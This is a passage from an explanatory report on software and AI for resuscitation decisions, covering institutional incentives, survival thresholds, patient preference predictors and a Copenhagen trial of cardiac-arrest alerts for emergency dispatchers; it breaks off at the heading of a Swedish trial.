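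Hospitals also have interests, including in the statistics that the Swiss interviewee mentioned. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that the one-year survival rate at a heart transplant programme in Newark, New Jersey, had fallen to 84.2% in 2018. One patient suffered brain damage during his transplant and never woke up. The team, worried about its survival rate, kept him alive without offering his family options such as hospice care. In a recording of a staff meeting, the programme's head called this "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", because regulators might otherwise close the programme. Federal inspectors later found no evidence that doctors had told the next of kin about the poor prognosis written in the records. The hospital disputed some of the findings and said that staff had spoken with the family repeatedly.

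A hospital can use software to pursue a goal similar to the one in Newark, where no software was involved. Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* summarises an NBC News investigation of HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company. Staff at two of its hospitals described an algorithm, the "vulnerability index", that identified the patients most likely to die soon. High-ranking patients became candidates for palliative care, which aims at comfort. Click2Houston's *Doctors, families say HCA hospitals press them to move loved ones* (2023) adds that transfers from HCA hospitals to hospice care grew faster than the national average, while deaths in its hospitals were below average.

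HCA rejects the accusation. In a statement to Healthcare Dive (2023), it said that care in its hospitals rests only on physicians' independent judgement of what is best for the patient. The figures don't settle the matter, because some dying patients benefit from an earlier offer of palliative care, and a good prediction could help staff to make that offer. But a patient who dies in a hospice after a transfer isn't counted among the hospital's own deaths. Staff could therefore use even a perfectly accurate index to help the patient or to improve the hospital's statistics. In Newark, keeping a patient alive for a year improved the statistic, whereas moving a dying patient out lowers a hospital's count of deaths.

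Insurers have a more direct financial interest. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over, began a programme called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain. Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, these companies can earn a share of the savings when they refuse a request. To discourage unjustified refusals, a licensed clinician must review each one, companies lose the payment if an appeal succeeds, and those with poor accuracy or slow decisions earn less.

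The penalty for poor quality may be too small to matter. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter piece that opposes the programme, quotes the agency's actuary warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

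Refusals alone do not prove harm, since some of the requests may have been for useless treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, in a comparison with other states, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. So far the programme covers treatments that can wait, but a planning document among EFF's records lists air ambulance transport as a possible addition.

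An insurer can also make a tool's advice close to mandatory. UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to project how long patients will need rehabilitation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* repeats a report by the health news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide, but if STAT's account is right, employees had little freedom to depart from it. Families of two patients who died are suing. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, says that a court in March 2026 ordered the company to disclose a wide range of information about its use of AI. The court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

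Patients can appeal against an insurer's refusal, though not always in time. Ross and Herman, reporting for STAT, quote a manager at a New York hospice hospital who says that patients with three months to live face appeals lasting up to two and a half years. But nobody can reverse a decision to stop CPR once the patient has died, so if an interested party has influenced the software, someone needs to find out before staff use it.

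### Fear of lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits could still affect the software's recommendations, because patients and families can sue the company that sells it. A cautious developer might expect more lawsuits over stopping resuscitation too early than over continuing too long, and might therefore set the software to recommend continuing in every doubtful case. Staff already say that worry about complaints makes them continue resuscitation, so software set this way would add to that tendency. This is conjecture, but it follows from the same incentives that make doctors defensive.

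Fear of lawsuits can also affect software through its training data. If doctors continued CPR for legal reasons, a model trained on their decisions will learn to favour continuing too. Asking doctors about invented patients, whose families cannot sue, can reduce this problem. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, did this for decisions about life support in Dutch intensive care. They left staffing, pressure on beds and experience of litigation out of the case descriptions, while accepting that all of these influence real decisions. Doctors who have practised defensively for years may still answer from habit.

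The clinician who receives the advice remains exposed to the law, and may even come to fear the consequences of disagreeing with the software.

### When is resuscitation futile?

Suppose a developer has no financial interest, no fear of being sued and a model whose predictions are exactly right. Someone must still decide how small a chance of survival counts as futile. The following figures are invented, and describe 1,000 patients in cardiac arrest:

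| Predicted chance of survival | Patients | Would survive with continued CPR | Would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 2 | 398 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 | 291 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |

If the software recommends stopping whenever the chance of survival is below 1%, crews avoid 398 futile attempts and lose 2 people who would have survived. Raising the threshold to 5% avoids another 291 futile attempts but loses 9 more people who would have survived, or about 32 attempts avoided per additional death. The model is equally accurate at both thresholds, so choosing between them is a value judgement, as it is with the termination-of-resuscitation rules. That judgement also has to consider the distress to families and the time crews could have spent on other patients.

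Any survival threshold for stopping resuscitation implies a judgement about how much worse it is to lose a survivor than to make a futile attempt. Let *p* be the chance of survival, and suppose that losing a survivor is *k* times as bad as a futile attempt. Continuing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, the chance that the attempt is futile, and stopping has an expected harm of *k* × *p*. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1). A threshold of 1% implies that losing a survivor is 99 times as bad as a futile attempt, and a threshold of 5% implies that it is 19 times as bad.

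People disagree about these values even when they agree about the prognosis, as some doctors in Kidd and colleagues' survey did over a 1% chance. Patients may disagree even more. Biller-Andorno and colleagues illustrate their tool with a message that people like the user would want CPR as long as the chance of leaving hospital alive was over 30%. The 30% figure is only an example, but it is higher than the average survival rate after cardiac arrest in UK hospitals. A patient who held that view would refuse CPR in many cases where doctors would see good reason to try.

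Developers make another value judgement when they choose which outcome to predict. If they choose good or moderate brain function, about one in five survivors in the US registry would count as a failure. Some patients would agree, and others would be appalled.

Software can improve on current practice here, because people can inspect and dispute a written threshold in a way they can't with a doctor's private sense of futility. But this only helps if the developer publishes the threshold. Accuracy tests alone would not show that a hospital had raised it to save intensive care beds, because the predictions would not change.

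### Does software give the same answer every time?

The strongest argument for software is consistency. A fixed model that receives the same information produces the same output at 3 a.m. as at noon, whoever is on duty. This is an advantage even if the model is biased, and it makes bias easier to find because a researcher can change one fact about a patient and see how the output changes.

To build the Dutch system, for example, Thoral and colleagues gave 25 invented cases to 36 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals. For each case, the doctors chose between continuing life support, continuing it for a trial week and withdrawing it. The researchers then estimated how much weight the doctors gave to each of twelve facts, such as age, frailty, expected lung damage and whether the patient would accept future disability. The system adds up these weights to score each option, then converts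 the scores into the percentage of doctors expected to choose each one.

The published weights make it possible to work through a case. Take a 70-year-old who is somewhat frail but had more than five years to live before this illness. The patient is not improving, though suffering is limited, and the doctors expect mild heart problems, moderate lung impairment and some disability from brain injury. The patient would possibly accept that disability. The table gives the model's result for this patient, and then for the same patient with one fact changed:

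| Patient | Continue | Trial week | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Aged 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Severe lung impairment expected | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Would probably not accept disability | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The patient's values have the largest effect, but age also has a large effect even when frailty, earlier life expectancy and expected impairments are the same. Some of the age effect may reflect real differences in prognosis that the form does not record. The rest would be bias, which the model would apply consistently to every patient.

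The lung example shows a limit to software's consistency. Expected impairment is a doctor's forecast, and for the same patient, the share who would continue is 56% if one doctor enters "moderate" but 31% if another enters "severe". A model that depends on such forecasts will pass on much of the noise that Kidd and colleagues found in doctors' estimates. Measurements such as blood tests would leave less room for that noise.

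The model's output also depends on whose decisions it learns from. The doctors still training in intensive care gave frailty much more weight than the fully qualified specialists did. Thoral and colleagues also cite similar experiments in which the general public chose to withdraw life support more often than doctors and nurses did. The researchers worry that their system could reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why it displays percentages instead of a recommendation. A doctor who sees that only 9% of colleagues would continue may still find it hard to go against the majority.

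Consistency can do harm when the shared answer is wrong. Doctors who all rely on the same model may repeat a mistake that one of them might have noticed if they had judged independently. A second opinion from a colleague who consulted the same software adds little. It would therefore be sensible for doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are less consistent by default. They compose an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in choosing each piece, so the same question can produce different advice. Operators can turn the randomness off, but small numerical differences in how the computers process a request can still change the answer. The wording of the question also affects the answer, and two clinicians will rarely describe a patient in identical words. The supplier may also replace the model with a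 newer version that answers differently. A hospital that wants consistent advice from a language model would have to keep to one version, submit the same cases repeatedly in several wordings and measure how often the recommendation changes.

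## Can software predict whether an unconscious patient would want resuscitation?

A consistent recommendation can still differ from what the patient would have wanted. Someone in cardiac arrest cannot say what they want, and many people never write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept or refuse. If there is time, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a spouse or close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. It works only if surrogates know the patient's wishes and can separate them from their own.

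A patient preference predictor is software that estimates what the patient would choose, either to replace the surrogate's estimate or to give the surrogate a second one. To be useful, it has to be more accurate than the guesses that relatives and doctors already make.

### How well do relatives know what patients want?

To test surrogates, researchers ask people who can still answer whether they would want a treatment such as CPR in a hypothetical situation, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors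 did worse than relatives.

The later review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Shalowitz and colleagues report that explicit discussion beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, but a 1994 study in the dementia review linked it with a clear improvement.

Relatives tend to overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew* (2025), Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well. The share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Strict scoring explains some of the low figures, because "important" counted as wrong if the partner had said "very important". Respondents got an average of 1.9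 right on the three questions about specific treatments, including CPR.

One reason for the errors is that people put their own preferences in place of the patient's. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. They were judging a stranger, so they may have had little other information to use. Even when participants knew from an advance directive that the patient wanted treatment, they were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient also had dementia.

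### The tool that Biller-Andorno and colleagues propose

Biller-Andorno and colleagues want software to predict the code status that a patient would have chosen after well-informed thought about the benefits and harms of CPR. The simplest version would work in three steps:

1. Trained staff discuss CPR with a large number of patients and record what each one decides.
2. They also record facts that might explain the decision, such as the patient's health, life expectancy, quality of life, religious beliefs and sense of obligation to others.
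3. For a new patient, the software finds the most similar people in this database and reports what they chose.

A plain yes or no leaves out something important, because many people would accept CPR if it had a good chance of working and refuse it otherwise. In a more advanced version, staff would therefore ask each patient for several decisions, one for each possible outlook. Suppose that 100 similar patients have answered. Of these, 20 want CPR however small the chance of leaving hospital alive, 30 want it if the chance is at least 5%, 25 if it is at least 15%, and 15 if it is at least 30%. The other 10 never want it. The software first predicts the new patient's chance of survival and then counts how many of the 100 would accept CPR at that chance:

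| Predicted chance of survival | Similar patients who would want CPR |
|---|---|
| 3% | 20 of 100 |
| 10% | 50 of 100 |
| 20% | 75 of 100 |
| 40% | 90 of 100 |

These numbers are invented, but the result does depend on two predictions, and an error in the first carries over into the second. If the software puts the chance of survival at 20% when it is really 10%, it will report that a clear majority of similar patients would want CPR, even though they are evenly split. The same method could use the risk of severe brain damage instead of the chance of survival.

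Biller-Andorno and colleagues describe two possible uses for the tool. In one, a patient about to go into hospital for surgery can't decide about CPR. The tool shows what similar people would choose and how their choice changes with the likely outcome, and the patient can discuss this with family or a doctor. A poor prediction does limited harm here because the patient still decides.

In the other, the hospital's record system detects that a patient's code status is missing and prompts staff to check whether the patient is able to decide. If so, it prompts them to discuss code status with the patient. If not, it prompts them to look for an advance directive or consult the patient's legal representative. It shows a prediction only when neither is reasonably available. Staff would then see, for example, the percentage of patients with the same expected outcome who had chosen "CPR no", along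 with a reminder to ask the patient if he or she regains the ability to decide.

### Why old code status entries are poor training data

The Swiss hospital where Biller-Andorno and colleagues did their interviews has about 120,000 recorded resuscitation decisions. The researchers advise against training the software on these records because their interviews showed that some entries are a busy doctor's guess or a placeholder that nobody corrected. In a BMJ blog post about the project, the team describes how hard it was to decide what the software should predict. The options included the code status a patient had, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that doctor and patient would have agreed on.

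*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study from several hospitals in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' expressed end-of-life wishes in only 30.2% of cases. A model could reproduce such records almost perfectly and still be wrong about what most of the patients wanted. It would also learn differences between ethnic groups in DNAR orders, but could not tell whether they came from the patients or the clinicians. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out the same danger.

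Asking people directly is better, but their answers may rest on false beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues studied 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over and found that those who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues therefore insist on well-informed choices. This requirement makes the data expensive, because each example requires a careful conversation with a trained person.

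### What researchers have built and tested

Shalowitz and colleagues based the first predictor on a single rule, which assumes that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of a life in which they can reason, remember and communicate. Opinion research suggested that many Americans feel this way. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor that uses machine learning. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) used a language model for the same task.

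| Predictor | Information it uses | Test | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | The expected outcome, with one rule for everyone | Invented cases from earlier studies of surrogates | 78.5% | Surrogates: 78.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Demographic data, likely health-record data or richer personal data, in three separate models | CPR wishes of 1,811 people in a Swiss survey | Up to 70.6% | Partners: less accurate |
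| Sim and colleagues | The person's stated values and feedback | 75 CPR decisions by 15 people | 74.7% | No surrogates tested |

The percentages don't show which predictor is best, because the tests differed in difficulty. In the cases that Shalowitz and colleagues used, surrogates also scored 78%, ten points above their usual average. Many of these cases involved familiar situations, such as a permanent coma, where most people give the same answer. Still, a rule that used no information about the individual did as well as the surrogates.

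The Swiss result is the most relevant to cardiac arrest. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63.3% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811 participants, software that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best machine-learning model, which used information about each person, was only about seven percentage points more accurate.

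Partners in the survey could answer "don't know", and whether those answers count as mistakes affects the model's advantage over them. The survey asked about CPR in the person's current state of health, which most of Meier and colleagues' respondents rated as good or better. Someone who wants CPR now may not want it after months of serious illness. The model also learned from ordinary survey answers, not from the informed conversations that Biller-Andorno and colleagues call for. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, five times, which guards against memorising the answers but doesn't show how it would perform on hospital patients.

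Sim and colleagues studied 15 people aged 41 to 68 in Singapore. Each participant first told the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagreed. They decided about CPR in each one before seeing the system's recommendation and its reasons.

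In 65 of 75 cases (86.7%, the study's headline figure), participants said the recommendation matched what they would want. But it matched their original decision in only 56 cases (74.7%). In the remaining nine of those 65, they had chosen the opposite and accepted the recommendation after reading the reasons. The higher figure thus combines prediction with persuasion. A patient thinking about code status before surgery may welcome a good argument, although it could also talk them out of a considered view. Only the lower figure is relevant to an unconscious patient, who can't be persuaded.

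Here, too, giving everyone the group's most common answer for each situation would have done nearly as well as the system, matching 53 of the 75 decisions, although that answer was known only afterwards. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4o. To show that their predictions are specific to the individual, researchers would have to test them against both this kind of simple rule and the person's actual surrogate.

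### Is a prediction from other people's choices the patient's own choice?

If 80% of people like a particular patient would refuse CPR, that figure does not show whether the patient belongs to the 80% or the 20%. One of the Swiss clinicians mentioned patients who are ill but want to live until a certain event. A patient waiting for a grandchild's wedding may want CPR for a reason that no database of similar people contains. Critics conclude that following the group's preference does not respect the patient's autonomy, even when the prediction is correct.

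Defenders can reply that doctors must do something, and that the patient is not making the decision under current practice either. If software guesses right more often than relatives do, more patients get what they would have chosen. Patients may care both about which decision is made and about who makes it, and Shalowitz and colleagues see a conflict between the two. They suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they would rather rely on a relative or on a predictor. That would answer the objection for anyone who did so, but predictors are meant mainly for people without a directive.

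Surrogates seem willing to use predictions as advice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions, and 21 supported the idea. But they wanted to decide for themselves how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor at all because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a more accurate estimate of the patient's wishes would not address their objection.

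In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose to address the autonomy objection by adapting a language model to the individual. They would use material such as the person's own writing and records, so that the prediction would reflect that person's values rather than a group's.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that people don't need a prediction if the patient's records contain relevant evidence about treatment wishes, because they can read that evidence directly and with more of its context. If the records contain no such evidence, the paper argues, a language model will still produce a plausible answer, but it will at best reflect what people in general want.

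The second half of this argument is stronger, because a fluent answer in the patient's own style could easily convince a grieving family that it came from real knowledge of the patient. Reading ten years of messages while a relative is in intensive care takes longer than the first half implies. But the natural solution is software that finds the relevant passages and shows them to the family with their dates, which does not require predicting anything.

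*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the personalised approach, partly because surrogates find these decisions so stressful. They may feel solely responsible for a guess on which a relative's life depends. A prediction could relieve some of that burden if it agreed with them, but might add to the burden if it didn't.

### The Italian committee's objections

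In a related proposal, an American team suggested that AI could search recorded conversations between patients and clinicians for end-of-life wishes, or build a profile of the patient from purchases, social media and other digital traces. The ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care, says hospitals should reject this proposal "in its current form" (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes*).

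Some of their objections concern the recordings. Health services can't guarantee that such sensitive data will stay confidential, and patients may speak less openly if they know others might listen later. A transcript leaves out tone, pauses and facial expressions. If a patient changes their mind and makes one clear request, software might also give it too little weight because it differs from everything they said before.

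Furlan and colleagues are even more doubtful about digital traces. People visit websites and buy things for many reasons, and social media algorithms influence some of what they do online. If a profile built from these traces contradicts the family's account, somebody has to decide which to believe while the family is already in distress.

These are good reasons not to infer a refusal of CPR from shopping habits. They are weaker objections to the tool that Biller-Andorno and colleagues propose, which would learn from explicit decisions about CPR and not need recordings of private conversations. A recording in which the patient plainly refuses CPR also seems better evidence than a relative's memory of the same conversation, if the patient agreed to be recorded.

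The committee's concern about delegation applies to every predictor. Clinicians often have little training or time for end-of-life conversations, and an automatic answer gives them another reason to avoid the subject. Biller-Andorno and colleagues share this concern and want staff trained in communication as well as in the software. Their design starts with the conversation and leaves the prediction until last, but it relies on what staff enter, so a doctor in a hurry could mark a drowsy patient as unable to decide and go straight to the prediction. A hospital could check for this by counting how often staff talk to patients about CPR before and after introducing the tool.

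According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Software could therefore reproduce a person's earlier answer exactly and still be wrong about what they would want now. This problem affects relatives and advance directives just as much.

### Before the arrest or during it?

According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in clinical practice, 18 years after the first proposal. The paper attributes this to researchers designing predictors as substitutes for advance directives. Such a predictor produces a few general preferences for every situation, so it has the same weaknesses as an advance directive. For example, "Would not want life support" doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient would accept two weeks on a ventilator to see how much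 brain function returns.

The paper instead recommends designing predictors for a particular setting, such as intensive care after severe brain injury. There is usually enough time in that setting to compare a prediction with what the family knows and to question the prediction if the two disagree.

*Goal-Concordant Care After Severe Acute Brain Injury* suggests that decisions for these patients need to improve, but that prediction can only help so much. Researchers asked the families of 214 patients what the patient would want and what care the patient was receiving. The care matched in 88% of cases when families thought the patient would want to live as long as possible, but in only 27% when they thought the patient would put comfort first. Some of that mismatch may be sensible, because doctors need time to establish the prognosis and can withdraw treatment later. But these families already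 had a view of what the patient wanted, so a predictor that told them the same thing would not have fixed the mismatch. It might have helped the 12% of families who were unsure, most of whom thought the patient was receiving life-extending care.

Software predictions are much harder to use during a cardiac arrest. An ambulance crew may not know the patient's name, so the software would have little more to go on than sex and approximate age. In hospital, the software could calculate and store a prediction at admission, so speed would not be a problem, but staff would still have to decide whether the prediction was certain enough to justify withholding CPR.

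As with survival thresholds, how certain a prediction of refusal must be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If withholding CPR from someone who wants it is nine times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't, the prediction would have to be at least 90% certain. The ratio is lower when CPR is very unlikely to work, but the poor prognosis is then already a reason to stop.

A model that is right about 70% of the time overall will rarely justify 90% certainty about one person. According to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), when doctors don't know a patient's wishes in an acute emergency, they act in the patient's best interests, which for most patients with a reasonable chance of survival means starting CPR. A predictor could instead run at admission and flag patients who have no recorded code status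 and are fairly likely to refuse CPR, so that staff know whom to ask first. If a prediction was wrong, staff would have spent time on one conversation.

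## Do AI alerts improve what emergency staff actually do?

Even an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers have tested this most directly in emergency call centres, where software analyses calls or staff notes and advises the dispatcher who decides what help to send. In a Copenhagen trial, alerts about possible cardiac arrests made no clear difference, although the software identified more arrests than the dispatchers did. In a Swedish trial, dispatchers mostly followed advice about which patient should get the next ambulance, and their choices improved slightly.

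### What the software found in old recordings

The Copenhagen software, made by the Danish company Corti, transcribes calls and uses the transcript to estimate whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that the software could spot 95% of arrests, compared with about 73% for the city's dispatchers.

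*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller advantage for the software. The researchers ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from the whole of 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers, and was faster, with a median time of 44 seconds against 54.

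The two mostly recognised the same arrests:

| | Dispatcher recognised it | Dispatcher missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognised it | 655 | 117 |
| Software missed it | 10 | 136 |

Alerts could have helped dispatchers recognise at most 117 more arrests, the ones that only the software recognised. In these calls, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the dispatcher less often asked whether the patient was conscious. The collapse was also more likely to have been witnessed, which may have made the arrest harder to recognise, because patients often gasp just after their heart stops and a caller can mistake this for breathing.

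Where the patient's sex was known, dispatchers had recognised 71% of arrests in women and 73% in men. The software recognised 83% and 85%, leaving the small gap between the sexes almost unchanged.

The software also raised more false alarms than the dispatchers did. 21% of its alarms were right, compared with 33% of theirs. Blomberg and colleagues therefore advised against letting it send ambulances by itself. They suggested that dispatchers use its alerts as a prompt to ask again about breathing and consciousness.

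The 84.1% figure is weak evidence of what would happen in a call centre. The study compared software working alone with dispatchers working alone. No dispatcher saw the software's verdicts, so the study did not test what the two would do together. The figure also counts verdicts that the software reached by the end of a recording, when a dispatcher might already have hung up. Computer Sweden's *SOS Alarm får AI-stöd för att bedöma nödsamtal*, an article about the Swedish emergency operator's plan to adopt Corti's technology, misreported the study as a comparison of operators with AI, who recognised 84% of arrests, and operators without it, who recognised 72%.

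### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested dispatchers and software together on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed or suppressed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out.

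Most calls dropped out before the final analysis:

| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Emergency calls received | 226,130 |
| Calls the software processed | 169,049 |
| Calls it flagged as a suspected arrest | 5,847 |
| Calls randomised | 5,242 |
| Calls in the main analysis | 654 |

The first loss happened because the servers were too small and kept going down. The last happened because the researchers excluded 87.5% of the calls after randomising them, mostly because the Danish cardiac arrest registry did not confirm an arrest. They also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, calls forwarded from other services, arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew and cases where someone had started CPR before calling.

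Exclusions after randomisation can distort a trial if the treatment affects who drops out. For example, an alert might lead to CPR on a patient who would otherwise have received none and never entered the registry. The Copenhagen trial shows no sign of this, since 12.3% of the calls with an alert and 12.6% of those without stayed in the analysis. But the exclusions also remove almost all the false alarms from the main result, so it measures the benefit of alerts without their downsides.

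Even that benefit was small:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The 2.6 percentage point difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful gain.

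The trial also left less room for improvement than its planners expected. They chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between software and dispatchers in the old recordings. That gap was measured across all arrests, but the trial included only those the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points.

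The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds in the group whose alerts were generated but hidden. On most calls, dispatchers seem to have reached their own conclusion without the alert speeding them up.

The trial has some weaknesses that could have hidden an effect. Every dispatcher worked in both groups, so anyone who learned from the alerts could have become better at recognising arrests without them. Blomberg and colleagues also think they should have trained the dispatchers more. The study protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2019), is dated almost a year after the trial began. Late registration makes it harder to check whether researchers changed their main outcome, but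 researchers who change it usually end up with a more favourable result than this one.

### Why fewer than one alert in five was right

The software worked as well on live calls as on the old recordings. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, but most of its alerts were wrong because cardiac arrests are rare even among emergency calls.

The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. It flagged 85.0% of the arrests (about 944) and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls (about 4,370). Its positive predictive value was therefore about 18% (944 of roughly 5,310 flagged calls).

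| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms | about 4,370 | about 670 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 18% | 56% |

The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6%, only about two points higher than the software's, but this meant less than a sixth as many false alarms. (Their figures include some calls on which they saw an alert.)

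The same software's alerts would be right much more often if arrests were more common. If one call in ten concerned an arrest, about 78% of alerts would be right, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. To judge how likely an alert is to be right, a call centre therefore needs to know how common arrests are among its own calls, as well as the supplier's accuracy figures.

### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

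Blomberg and colleagues estimated afterwards that if dispatchers in the group that saw alerts had obeyed every one, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the rest about 20 seconds sooner. The gain of 22 is true by definition, because the software had flagged every arrest in the analysis. Dispatchers in the other group missed another 32, so the possible gain across both groups is 54 more arrests recognised.

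Obeying the alerts would also have led to more unnecessary emergency responses. Across both groups, 4,283 alerts were false. Dispatchers had already sent the full response for a suspected arrest to nearly two-thirds of these calls, presumably because the patients seemed very ill. Sending it to the other 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. There would have been about 28 unnecessary full responses for each additional arrest recognised.

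As with the survival thresholds for stopping CPR, the right choice depends on how the harms of the two errors compare. Obeying every alert is worthwhile if a missed arrest is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Many people would accept that ratio because the patient may die, although most patients die even when the dispatcher recognises the arrest. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points (a figure chosen for illustration), the city would have to send about 560 unnecessary responses for each additional survivor. Some of those physicians would be unavailable for other emergencies.

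Only about one alert in 85 appears to have identified a cardiac arrest that dispatchers would otherwise have missed, although others could have saved time. The software showed 2,581 alerts during the trial. In the main analysis, 318 of them concerned a real arrest, and judging by the comparison group, dispatchers would have recognised all but about 30 of those unaided. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was talking had good reason to disregard an alert.

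So the dispatchers' behaviour was not clearly a mistake. It would be biased if they ignored alerts more often for some groups of patients, such as those whose callers spoke poor Danish, but the trial results do not include such a comparison.

Experts disagree somewhat about the main cause of this result. Blomberg and colleagues emphasise that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, though they also want better specificity. Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues attribute it mainly to false alarms in *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA* (2023), a draft review for an international resuscitation committee. The second explanation seems more useful, because training dispatchers to obey the same alerts would help them recognise more arrests but would also lead to unnecessary responses to false alarms.

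A third possibility is to ask less of dispatchers. Under the trial's instructions, they had to respond to each alert by either sending a full response or doing nothing. They could instead ask again about breathing, as suggested earlier, which would take a few seconds. They would have had to do this on about 1,570 calls in 16 months, or three a day across the whole centre, counting only the alerts that would have changed the response. Some callers can't reach the patient and others mistake gasping for breathing, so nobody knows how many of the 54 missed arrests a second question would have revealed, but it would be easy to test.

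### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

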